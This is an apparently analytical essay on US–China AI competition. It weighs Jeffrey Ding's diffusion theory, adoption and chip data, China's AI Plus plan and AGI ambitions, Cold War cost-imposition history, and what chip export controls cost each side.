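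Ding applied the theory to AI in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (September 2025). He argued that the United States was preparing for the wrong race, a sprint to AGI that would end within a few years, and set out a national strategy for a "diffusion marathon" instead. In a later interview with the South China Morning Post, excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he said this marathon would last decades and had no obvious finish line, and that the test was whether breakthroughs from leading laboratories reached small and medium-sized businesses in places like Iowa or Qinghai, an inland Chinese province.

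Ding's 2024 essay called for more support for community colleges, for centers that test new technology and do applied research for companies, and for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a program that sends specialists to help smaller manufacturers. He did not oppose research funding, but thought Washington recommended it out of habit for every strategic technology. He also thought that trying to keep AI from China through visa refusals and chip controls was futile, since no country had monopolized the basic inventions of earlier industrial revolutions. In 2026 he gave the Trump administration some credit for recognizing slow adoption as a bottleneck, but thought its other policies had done far more harm than good to America's ability to spread AI.

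### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

Ding told the South China Morning Post that electricity did not raise American productivity until about four decades after the first dynamo. AI may take much less time, because most users already own the equipment. More than 1.2 billion people used AI within three years, according to Microsoft research quoted in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026).

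AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could shorten the delay further. People had to rewire factories to use electric motors, but an agent can itself write the software that connects it to a company's records and machines. If agents do much of this work, a shortage of engineers will slow a country's adoption less. That would weaken the link between broad skills and fast adoption that Ding's theory relies on.

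Programming already shows how fast AI adoption can be. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counted the pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code, that involved AI agents on the platform GitHub. There were 83,000 in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase in ten months. But programmers can adopt AI more easily than most workers because they work entirely on computers, can test a result within minutes and rarely need a regulator's permission.

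The general public has adopted AI more slowly. Microsoft estimated that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the first half of 2025 and 31.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The figure reached 33 percent by the second quarter of 2026, according to *微软报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). These figures probably overstate the economic effect, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user. A delay of years instead of decades now looks likely for programming and plausible for other office work. The comparison with electricity is still reasonable for hospitals, building sites and most factories.

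If agents did make adoption quick and easy everywhere, the country with the better models would benefit almost at once, and invention would matter more than Ding believes. He also has no historical case of a technology that could do research on its own successors. He answers that many people in every generation think they live at a uniquely important time. That is a fair warning about human judgment, but it does not rebut METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research.

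The history can be read in other ways. Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the winners had other advantages, such as Britain's coal and America's huge domestic market. Growing economies can also afford more machines, so wide adoption may be partly a result of growth as well as a cause. These points make Ding's cases weaker evidence than they seem when presented together, but they don't refute his argument.

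Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023 that his analysis was mainly about economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A small unit with the best hacking model can use it whether or not businesses have adopted AI, but slow adoption can still waste a military lead.

### American and Chinese strengths in 2026

Ding's data suggest that China's comparative advantage is in invention, the reverse of the hypothetical example. He separated the measures of innovation from the measures of diffusion in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by a United Nations agency. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation, compared with 11.9 for America, and 47.2 on diffusion, compared with 26.9 for America. If these ranks are a fair guide, China was behind in both but much closer in invention. Ding has also told The Wire China, a magazine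 about the Chinese economy, that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) takes the opposite view, suggesting that China may be years ahead in deploying AI at scale and citing China's factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. The two accounts differ partly because Ding's figures are six years old and partly because they define adoption differently.

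The United States leads in frontier research, with released Chinese models four to nine months behind in 2026. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has led the later stages of model training at the Allen Institute for AI, visited laboratories in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in April 2026. In *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026), an interview on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), he described a widespread shortage of computing power. Most teams trained their models on chips from the American company Nvidia and used chips from China's Huawei only to run finished models. The shortage left them less room to try new designs that might fail. American companies also had a large industry producing specialized training data, and they learned from how customers used their closed models.

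Chinese researchers have responded by getting more from the chips they have. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, describes methods such as activating only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text and shrinking the model with less precise number formats. Chan, one of Webster's marathoners, gave this account to a House committee in April 2026. American companies use such methods too, but they are much more central to the work of Chinese laboratories, mostly out of necessity.

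Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly from a weak position. They had nearly 41 percent of China's market for AI chips in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. Each chip is still well behind Nvidia's. Huawei therefore links hundreds of its chips into larger systems, which use more power for the same work.

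Estimates of the hardware gap differ so much partly because data-center capacity and AI computing power are different measures. Campus Technology gives data-center capacity as 53.7 gigawatts in the United States and 31.9 in China, a ratio of less than two to one. Kahl reported a ratio of about seven to one in AI computing power. Many data centers run ordinary internet services instead of AI, and a gigawatt that supplies weaker chips produces less computing.

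Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* has the latest adoption estimates that cover both countries. In the second half of 2025, 28.3 percent of working-age people in the United States used generative AI, compared with 16.3 percent in China. The American share had also grown faster, by about 2 percentage points in six months, compared with 0.9 in China. But Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, which makes the Chinese estimate less certain. China has more than four times as many working-age people as the United States, so it probably had more than twice as many users.

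These figures count people, not companies, which seriously limits their use for a theory about productivity. The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking with 70.1 percent, but it is very unlikely to overtake the United States or China soon. Comparable figures for companies are scarce and old. According to Ding's testimony, in 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, which most of them need for AI, and the Chinese rate was less than half that. Adoption is a concern in the United States too. CSIS's *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption* credits Washington and Silicon Valley with building up the supply of AI, but warns that this will bring benefits only if the rest of the economy soon generates enough demand for it.

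China's strongest case for an advantage is in manufacturing and robotics. Its companies already make electric cars, phones, batteries and sensors, and robots use many of the same parts. Chan reported that Unitree, a Chinese company, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO were trying out humanoids on their assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. In *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma* (Leong, 2026), the technology analyst Rui Ma adds that Chinese robot makers have a large market at home, unlike companies that sell only AI models.

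American companies remain strong in the software that controls machines. Chan considers Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving technology, and Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence among the best at building models for robots. He questions whether American companies can manufacture at the same scale. That doubt seems justified, although producing 5,000 humanoids is not evidence that they do useful work. Carmakers testing robots may still decide that human workers are cheaper.

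The evidence on talent depends on whether one looks at the elite or the wider workforce. By one measure Chan cites, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at top AI conferences in 2022. Lambert met people in their early twenties working on the core of important models, and thought Chinese companies and universities were much more closely connected than American ones. Ding had reported nearly the opposite for 2015 to 2019, when American companies and universities published more than twice as many joint AI papers as Chinese ones. Ding also counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 Chinese ones.

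Lambert's observations are more recent, but they come from a few famous laboratories, many of them near Tsinghua University in Beijing. China could have excellent young researchers in those laboratories and still lack people who can install AI in a provincial factory. The United States had about 2.2 million software developers in 2025, a record and up 8.5 percent from a year earlier, so the broad base of skills that Ding emphasizes was still growing.

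The two countries succeed abroad with different products. American companies earn far more from their models, most of which customers can use only through paid services. Chinese companies release many of theirs as open-weight models, and Chan reports that these have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Lambert thought the United States had lost the lead in open-weight models by the summer of 2025. He saw the Chinese releases mainly as a practical way for companies that are behind to win attention and customers. Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, relies heavily on a model from Alibaba.

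Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, partly because its chatbot is free and it has partnerships with companies such as Huawei. Microsoft found little use of DeepSeek in North America and Europe. Downloads are a poor measure of influence, since one developer may download ten models and use none. Even so, free models give Chinese companies a presence in countries where few customers can pay American prices.

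"Adoption" therefore covers too many different things for the two-activity example to describe the real rivalry. China's comparative advantage is probably in building machines that use AI and in supplying cheap models to others. The United States is ahead in research and chips, and a larger share of its people use AI. An American strategist who expected China to win every contest over adoption would concede areas where the United States is ahead.

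### AI Plus

In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for the AI Plus initiative, named for the idea of adding AI to other fields, such as manufacturing or medicine. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

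These targets are not comparable with Microsoft's 16.3 percent, which is the share of people who use generative AI. Officials could meet the targets quite easily if every new phone with an AI assistant counted. But the targets do show that Beijing wants local governments and companies to be judged on AI use, not on the quality of China's best model.

The priority predates the current boom. Georgetown Law's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* points out that China's 2017 national AI plan already described self-driving vehicles and better rail systems. Chan presents AI Plus as a continuation of that plan, with drug discovery, education and government services among its aims. The latest five-year plan also prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Embodied AI is also a main target of a new $138 billion national venture capital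 fund.

City governments do much of the practical work. Ma describes them as service providers for startups, improving conditions for all companies and letting the market choose the winners. Ding wants somewhat similar field services for small American manufacturers. The cities' approach may also produce waste, because many of them are likely to support the same fashionable industry. But a city that helps a hundred companies try robots will learn something about which uses work, even if most of the companies fail.

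### Is China pursuing AGI?

Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI to strengthen a wide range of industries and services, not to achieve AGI. Webster's essay in War on the Rocks quotes the analyst Will Rinehart, who similarly thinks Chinese officials are "far more concerned about near-term diffusion and large-scale adoption". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, considers AI Plus China's biggest AI policy in recent years. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes him as saying that President Xi Jinping sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries.

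Some Chinese companies, however, appear to be pursuing AGI. Chan himself noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research organization, told Thompson that Moonshot had the same goal and that other laboratories had talked to investors about AI that improves itself. Chorzempa called himself an outlier for taking these ambitions so seriously, but Liang's remarks are hard to dismiss as marketing because he made them in private.

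Some AI researchers also believe they are in a race. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on a personal blog that AI would probably match his own specialist programming within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his explanation that he carried on because other companies would build such models anyway, which left him no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". He particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu does not speak for DeepSeek or the Chinese government, but his reasoning matches that of Americans who see the rivalry as a sprint.

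China's investment in robots does not settle the question either. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, found that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge gradually from machines that learn in the physical world, while Americans more often expect software to improve itself very quickly. If the Chinese scientists are right, robots on assembly lines are also a step toward AGI, and American analysts who look only for giant data centers could miss that step.

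It is also hard to infer what Beijing believes from what it funds. A government with few advanced chips and many factories would favor adoption whether or not it thought AGI was close, because adoption costs it less. In *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain*, the economist Diana Choyleva (2026) argues that China can pursue frontier AI and wide deployment together. Beijing can leave the pursuit of AGI to companies that want it anyway and concentrate public money on adoption.

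The claim that China is not pursuing AGI is therefore mostly right about the government's published priorities but wrong about several leading Chinese companies. American planners can reasonably treat adoption as Beijing's main effort, but should not assume it will remain so. Sheehan thinks Chinese leaders judge new evidence about AI without presuming that it points to AGI, so strong enough evidence could change their minds. A likely early sign of such a shift would be a decision to move scarce chips from many companies to one or two laboratories.

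## Cost imposition and the Soviet case

Marshall's wish to steer Soviet spending is an example of cost imposition, which means making a rival spend more, or less usefully, than it otherwise would. The idea appeals to officials with tight budgets, who do not always use it carefully. In *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, Air Force colonel Kenneth Ekman (2014) recalls a Pentagon budget review in which a colleague defended the less cost-effective of two fighter programs by saying it would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman gave way because he did not understand the claim and could not answer it.

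To test such a claim, a planner has to predict the rival's habitual response to the move, compare what each side will pay, and ask what the rival would otherwise have bought. If the rival pays for new radars by buying fewer attack missiles, the move has made it less dangerous, but if it pays by making its people poorer, its other forces are as strong as before.

### How a move imposes costs

The economist Thomas Schelling set out much of the theory in the 1960s. *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (Schelling, 1967) was a reply to another economist, Frederic Scherer, who thought a country should weigh its own costs against its enemy's only if the enemy's military budget was fixed or the aim was to ruin the enemy's economy. Schelling began writing a confident defense of the principle of comparing costs, but found it more complicated than he had assumed.

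People had asked him, for example, whether to buy a $100 bulletproof vest as protection against a five-cent bullet. Anyone who wants to stay alive should buy the vest, even though it costs 2,000 times as much as the bullet. The ratio matters to the person with the gun, who has spent five cents and made an opponent spend $100 without hitting anyone.

This works only if the opponent buys the vest. If vests were unaffordable, the opponent would go without, and the bullet would impose no cost unless someone fired it. Schelling concluded that a country trying to divert its rival's money should want the rival's defense to be cheap enough that the rival buys it but expensive enough to hurt. Germany's air defense against Allied bombing in the Second World War met both conditions. According to a study he cites, Germany put up to a third of its military production into air defense at the peak of the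 air war.

Some costs are harmful to impose. Both sides in the Cold War wanted the Soviet Union to have reliable safeguards against launching missiles by accident. If an American move had made those safeguards more expensive, Soviet leaders might have paid for them by cutting something Washington feared. But they might instead have bought fewer safeguards, leaving both countries in more danger.

### The cost-exchange ratio

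The usual measure of success is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what a rival spends in response to a move divided by what the move cost. Suppose a country spends $10 billion from a military budget of $400 billion, and its rival responds with $30 billion from a budget of $200 billion. The ratio is 3. But the rival has spent 15 percent of its budget and the first country only 2.5 percent, so the ratio adjusted for budget size is 6. The adjusted ratio is the raw ratio multiplied by the first country's budget and divided by the rival's.

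Suppose that $25 billion of the response buys aircraft and radars that are as useful to the rival as what it gave up to buy them. The rival has then wasted only $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of its budget, the same share the first country spent. The adjusted ratio falls to 1 from 6, and the gain disappears. The result is the same if the rival would have spent that $25 billion on air defense anyway. A fair account also subtracts the value of what the first country got for its own $10 billion, since a bomber may be worth having even if the rival ignores it.

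The adjusted ratio also assumes that losing 1 percent of the budget hurts both sides equally. Schelling saw no reason to treat equal percentages of national output as equal sacrifices, or to value a rival's equipment at one's own prices, unless the two countries had similar economies. An adjusted ratio of 6 is therefore a reason to examine a move more closely, but it does not prove that the move was worthwhile.

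Failed moves lower the average ratio. If only one move in four draws the $30 billion response, the country spends $40 billion to get it, and the adjusted ratio for the whole program is 1.5. Ekman points out that histories of cost imposition mostly record successes, which historians often identified only afterward. The ratios in these histories are probably better than a planner should expect.

### American bombers and Soviet air defenses

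American bombers are the standard example of successful cost imposition. In a study that CSBA, a Washington defense research institute, published in the early 2010s, Andrew Krepinevich and two coauthors argued that the B-1 bomber forced the Soviet military to invest in air defenses "at the expense of offensive capabilities". If they were right, the case was almost ideal, because Soviet radars and interceptors posed little threat to American cities.

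American officials came to intend this effect only after they had been buying bombers for years. The B-47 and B-52 date from the 1950s. The earliest official statement Ekman cites is from January 1966, when Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, gave the cost to the Soviet Union as one reason for buying bombers. McNamara did not pursue the idea consistently. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024) recounts that he also cut the development of a low-flying bomber, hoping that American restraint would encourage Soviet restraint.

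Cost imposition was at most an afterthought for the B-52, but it was a deliberate purpose of the B-1 and the cruise missile. In December 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wrote to President Ford that the B-1 would "force large air defense expenditures" that Moscow could otherwise put into more worrying programs. Two months later he made the same argument for cruise missiles, which fly low enough to slip under radar. Marshall suggested in 1976 that the Pentagon plan this way more generally. Mahnken (2020) notes in *Forging the Tools of 21st Century Great Power Competition* that Marshall's approach influenced policy only informally under President Carter and became a formal program under Reagan. Even then, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told Congress that the aim was not to bankrupt the Soviet Union.

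The spending figures do not show a clear American advantage. The Soviet Union fielded more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft for air defense. The Pentagon put the cost of the missiles alone at $120 billion. Ekman calculated that the United States had spent about $128 billion, in 1987 dollars, buying its bombers, from the B-47 to the B-2, and the tankers that refuel them.

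Dividing the Soviet figure by the American one gives a ratio of slightly less than 1, but the two figures cover different things. The Soviet figure leaves out aircraft, guns, radars and crews. The American figure leaves out upgrades, bases, crews and fuel, but includes tankers that also served other aircraft. For the ratio to reach 2, American bombers would have had to cause at least $256 billion of Soviet spending, and more once American running costs were included. They may have done so, but nobody has published accounts detailed enough to show it. Ekman calls the case "a qualified success", which is generous because he found no reliable total for either side.

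A bigger problem for the story is that the Soviet Union was spending heavily on air defense long before Schlesinger wrote his memo. According to Balzer, it spent more on air defense than on its long-range nuclear forces from 1945 to the early 1960s. It continued to put about 15 percent of its military budget into air defense during the 1960s, although missiles were replacing bombers as the main threat and the United States was cutting its own air defenses. McNamara reportedly called such Soviet efforts "the greatest single military error in the world". The habits that Marshall and Loftus had identified sustained this spending.

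Supporters of cost imposition reply that this habit made the strategy work because it let American planners predict which threat would draw a response. They have a point, but the same habit makes it likely that much of the Soviet spending would have happened without the American move. The United States can take credit only for the increase that its new weapons caused.

That increase may have been small. Balzer writes that Soviet spending on air defense rose by 8 percent in the mid-1980s, as the United States deployed the B-1, cruise missiles and a new medium-range missile, the Pershing II. If air defense took 15 percent of the military budget and the military took about 15 percent of national output, the rise cost the Soviet Union about 0.2 percent of its output. In an earlier article, The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), Balzer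 applied the 8 percent to the whole defense budget, which would come to about 1.2 percent of output. Both pieces cite the same history of stealth aircraft. Whether the American effort was a nuisance or a serious burden depends on which figure is right, and both assume that Washington caused the entire increase.

### Missiles, submarines and missile defense

The MX, a large and accurate American missile that entered service in 1986, shows how a rival can benefit from its own response. A 1981 paper that reached Marshall's office described the MX as a "cost-inflicting move" because it would threaten Soviet silos and push Moscow to spend money on protecting its missiles. The Soviet Union did invest in a new class of mobile missiles, which were expensive but much harder to destroy than missiles in silos. Washington may have benefited too, since mobile missiles gave Moscow less reason to fire first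 in a crisis, but a cost-exchange ratio would not include either effect.

Weinberger claimed another success in anti-submarine warfare. The United States had quieter submarines, better equipment for detecting Soviet ones, and bases close to Soviet waters. In his account, improving these strengths led the Soviet Union to make "disproportionate expenditures" to protect its submarines. This effort also kept much of the Soviet fleet near home, where it posed less of a threat to the American coast.

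The effect on the Soviet fleet is plausible, but Weinberger was defending his own policies, and Ekman's account of the case gives no totals for either side. Soviet habits again offer another explanation. The Strategy Bridge describes the Soviet Navy as the defensive and fairly weak fleet of a land power, long short of money because of heavy spending on air defense. The fleet might have stayed close to home even if American submarines had been less capable.

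The Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan announced in 1983, was a program to develop defenses against ballistic missiles. Ekman writes in one chapter that the Soviet Union seems to have accepted that it could not compete with the program, and in another that the program appears to have led the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to admit that his country could no longer afford to compete militarily. Both could be true, but if Moscow did not try to match the program, the cost-exchange ratio was close to zero, because the United States spent the money and the Soviet Union mostly did not.

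Missile defense may still have helped the United States by making Soviet leaders more willing to negotiate. Schelling called this coercion and distinguished it from diversion, in which the rival spends money on something less threatening. The cruise missile and the Pershing II may have had a similar effect. A Soviet planner later said that the United States had deployed only a third of its new missiles in Europe when "we were already compromising". In 1987 the two countries agreed to ban all their land-based medium-range missiles. The agreement was an American success, but it came from a Soviet decision to stop competing, which is nearly the opposite of luring a rival into a wasteful race.

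### How much the Soviet military cost

The effect American pressure could have had depends partly on how heavy the Soviet military burden already was. In the 1970s and early 1980s the Soviet government published a defense budget of 17 to 18 billion rubles a year, or less than 3 percent of national output in 1980. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls this figure "a transparent lie". The government hid its spending on weapons and military research under civilian headings. According to the Hoover Institution, reporting cuts in military spending made Moscow's proposals for mutual reductions more convincing.

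The CIA ignored the official Soviet budget. Its analysts estimated how many tanks, aircraft and soldiers the Soviet Union had, worked out what each would cost in dollars, and converted the total into rubles. In the 1970s a secret Soviet figure for military spending in 1970 reached the West. It was 50 billion rubles, more than twice the CIA's estimate. The agency raised its estimate, although it said it would have done so anyway after updating its prices. Business Week reported the new range as 11 to 13 percent of Soviet output for 1970 to 1975, while some critics thought the share had reached 14 or 15 percent by 1975.

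Marshall believed the CIA's figures were still too low. Schlesinger had already accused American intelligence of "drastically underestimating" the burden in 1960. Both expected a long competition to strain the Soviet economy, so a high figure supported their strategy.

If the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending because it had missed thousands of tanks, the Soviet Union was stronger than Washington had thought. If it had counted the tanks correctly but priced them too low, the Soviet Union was no stronger, and its economy was under more strain. The CIA's talk of new prices suggests that much of the increase came from repricing, and so pointed to economic strain rather than greater strength. Yet scholars quoted in *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*, a newspaper story from January 1988, said that the higher estimates had helped Reagan win approval for his military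 buildup.

Harrison compared the estimates for 1980:

| Source of estimate | Share of Soviet national output, 1980 |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | 15.5 to 17.3% |
| William Lee, a former CIA employee and critic | 15.0 to 17.1% |
| CIA | 15.2% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar | 13.1% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, as revealed after 1989 | 7.9% |
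| Soviet budget, as published at the time | 2.8% |

Soviet officials revealed a fuller defense budget in 1989. On that basis, the burden in 1980 was about 8 percent, roughly half the CIA's figure. But the Soviet military bought its weapons at subsidized prices, so the budget understated their cost. It showed 34 billion rubles of weapons purchases in 1988, and adding Steinberg's figures for the subsidies brings the total to about 79 billion. Counting all the hidden costs he could find, including foreign aid and preparations for wartime mobilization, Steinberg put the burden at 20 to 21 percent of output in 1987 and 1988.

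An even higher figure comes from a document that may not be genuine. In 1991 or 1992 the economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of what appeared to be a secret Soviet report from January 1981. Its figures imply a burden of 22 to 25 percent in 1980, close to Germany's 23 percent in 1939. But some of them are suspiciously neat, such as exactly 40 percent of the total for upkeep of the armed forces and exactly 25 percent for weapons. Harrison scored the document on four tests of authenticity and gave it 21 points out of 40, about what one would get "by tossing a coin".

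The 8 percent figure is probably too low because of the subsidies, and figures above 20 percent depend on a doubtful document or a very broad definition of military spending. About 15 percent seems the most reasonable estimate for 1980. That is a very heavy burden for a country at peace; the United States spent about 6 percent at the height of Reagan's buildup.

### Did American pressure hasten the Soviet decline?

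The argument that cost imposition worked against the Soviet Union rests on a simple picture of the Soviet economy, which Harrison bases on a model by the economist Murray Wolfson. The Soviet Union had to replace worn-out equipment, give its people enough to keep them working, and maintain forces strong enough to deter the United States. If American military spending grew faster than the Soviet economy, these needs would eventually exceed what the country could produce.

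Suppose Soviet output is 100, the civilian minimum is 80 and the military minimum is 15, which leaves 5 to spare. Output and civilian needs both grow by 1 percent a year, but American spending pushes the military minimum up by 3 percent. The spare output is gone in about 15 years. After that, Soviet leaders have to let factories decay, let living standards fall or accept a weaker military.

Some Soviet leaders seem to have viewed their position this way. Balzer quotes Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, telling an American in 1983 that the Cold War was over and "you have won". In 1986 Gorbachev warned his colleagues that if they did not change their long-held positions, "we will lose in the end". Soviet military spending nevertheless kept rising in real terms until 1988 or 1989, according to two former Soviet officials whom Harrison cites.

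The first evidence for internal causes is that the Soviet economy slowed long before Washington had a strategy of cost imposition. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, the agency reported Soviet growth of only 2.5 percent for 1963, a decade before Schlesinger became secretary of defense. One bad year proves little, but American analysts were already describing a broader slowdown.

Harrison also doubts that a heavy military burden must lead to collapse. If a government pays for its forces by holding down consumption, people are poorer but the economy can grow as fast as before. If it cuts investment instead, growth slows for a time and may then recover. A planned economy might recover less easily than a market one, but economies can bear a lot of strain. Germany, for example, tripled its military production between 1941 and 1944 under heavy bombing, while still building new factories.

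The timing is also a problem for the argument that military pressure caused the collapse. Gorbachev reduced his military ambitions in the late 1980s to leave more for investment and consumers, yet the economy began to collapse in 1990, when the pressure should have been easing. If spending peaked only in 1988 or 1989, the cuts had little time to help, which weakens this objection. Still, if military spending had been the main cause, one would expect the crisis to come while the burden was growing.

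Even if the military burden did serious damage, most of that burden came from within the Soviet Union rather than from American pressure. Vitalii Kataev, a senior official interviewed after the Cold War, attributed the buildup of Soviet missiles to "a kind of internal arms race" within the defense industry. Air defense had taken a large share of the budget since 1945. Internal causes are therefore enough to explain why the Soviet economy slowed and why its military cost so much. American pressure probably hastened the decline somewhat, but more by convincing Soviet leaders that they could not keep up than by making them spend more.

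### Escalation and exhaustion

Imposing costs on a nuclear power can also make war more likely. Schelling pointed out that a country facing economic ruin does not have to accept it. It might prefer war, or threaten war to win concessions. Exhausting a rival is therefore safest when the rival has an acceptable way out, as Gorbachev did in negotiation.

A move can also be dangerous if it makes the rival's weapons harder to protect. In one of Schelling's models, a rival divides a fixed budget between missiles and protected launch sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site costs as much as a missile and the budget covers 100 missiles and sites in total. The United States could attack with 50 missiles, and a site has a 70 percent chance of surviving each missile aimed at it. To keep as many missiles as possible after such an attack, the rival buys about 66 missiles and 34 sites, and expects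 39 missiles to survive.

If an American invention doubles the cost of protecting a site, the rival's best choice is about 56 missiles and 22 sites, and it expects only 25 missiles to survive an attack. The move succeeds by the usual measure, because the rival spends more on protection and has 16 percent fewer missiles to attack with. But 36 percent fewer of its missiles can be expected to survive an attack, which would strengthen the temptation to fire first. American efforts to hunt Soviet missile submarines carried a similar risk.

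The country imposing the costs can also exhaust itself. Britain's battleship Dreadnought, introduced before the First World War, made older battleships obsolete. Some historians credit Britain with imposing heavy costs on Germany this way, but Britain had the largest navy, so it also had the most to lose. Ekman notes that Britain retired 150 ships, that the new ones cost up to 30 percent more than the class before them, and that one study found the two countries devoted equivalent resources to modernizing their navies.

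By the 2010s the United States was itself paying such costs. At the end of 2012 China had more than 1,100 short-range ballistic missiles opposite Taiwan, and its longer-range missiles could reach American bases in Japan and Guam. A single American battery of the THAAD missile-defense system cost about $800 million and protected only a small area. In 2013 General Herbert Carlisle, who commanded US air forces in the Pacific, said his command was "losing the cost imposition fight" in air and missile defense. Ekman thought the United States could not afford to defend every important site. He recommended some missile defenses at key bases, along with stronger shelters, spare runways, dispersed aircraft and equipment for quick repairs, so that the country would not have to buy an expensive interceptor for every cheap missile.

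## Cost imposition between the United States and China in AI

The United States and China each add to the other's costs in AI. The American government restricts sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so Chinese companies pay more for weaker substitutes. Chinese companies give away capable models trained partly on the outputs of American ones, and the Chinese government has restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers need. Judging these moves as cost imposition requires asking the same questions as for the Soviet bombers, such as what the rival would have bought anyway and whether anyone intended the result. These questions are hard to answer in AI because private companies pay much of the cost and publish few of the relevant figures.

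### What the chip controls cost China

China was supporting its chip industry long before the United States restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022. Chan traces Beijing's goal of leading in every major part of the industry by 2030 to plans from 2014. From that year through 2023, China spent 3.6 times as much as the United States on direct support for chipmaking, according to a CSIS study that Tom's Hardware reported. Almost nine of those ten years came before the October 2022 rules, so Washington can claim to have caused only part of the spending, as with Soviet air defenses.

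US export controls probably increased China's spending on chips. In Chan's account, the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and then the 2022 rules made self-sufficiency in chips a priority across the Chinese government. In May 2024 China set up its largest chip investment fund so far, with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) from the central government and state-owned banks and companies (Fortune, 2024). Tom's Hardware's *China mulls $70 billion domestic chip fabrication injection* reports that officials have since considered adding another $70 billion, which would be a cost only if they spent it.

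Chinese chipmakers also get less for their money. Export controls keep them from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, so they print each layer in several passes on older machines. Each pass adds cost and can introduce a flaw. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC's newest process packed transistors about as densely as N6, an older process at Taiwan's TSMC, but could not match N6 on cost or reliability.

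Flaws also limit the size of a chip, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. If a wafer had an average of 0.3 flaws per square centimeter, about 14 percent of pieces measuring 665 square millimeters would have no flaws, compared with 30 percent of pieces measuring 400. Huawei made almost exactly this reduction in the two main pieces of its latest AI chip, and Epoch AI thinks it probably did so to get more usable chips from each wafer.

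Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. The B300 does nearly seven times as many calculations per second, so the same amount of computing costs about 3.4 times as much on the Huawei chip. The gap may disappear in work that depends mainly on how fast a chip reads its memory, as running a finished model often does. But Nvidia's software is better, which makes Huawei's disadvantage larger in practice than in these figures.

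Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. If they cost $20,000 each, Chinese buyers would pay $30 billion for computing that would cost about $9 billion from Nvidia, an extra $21 billion. But most of these chips are simpler or older than the 950DT and may be cheaper. At an average price of $12,000, the extra cost would be $9 billion. Huawei accounted for about half of Chinese AI chip sales in 2025, so the extra cost across all Chinese chipmakers could be roughly double.

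### What the controls cost American companies

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the rule arrived. According to Fortune (2025), it lost another $2.5 billion in sales in the same quarter and expected to lose $8 billion in the next. (Adding the charge to the lost sales would count some of the same chips twice.)

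At that rate, Chinese customers were worth about $30 billion a year to Nvidia. Fierce Sensors reported that Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, put the whole Chinese market at $50 billion, but he was campaigning against the controls and had reason to give a high estimate.

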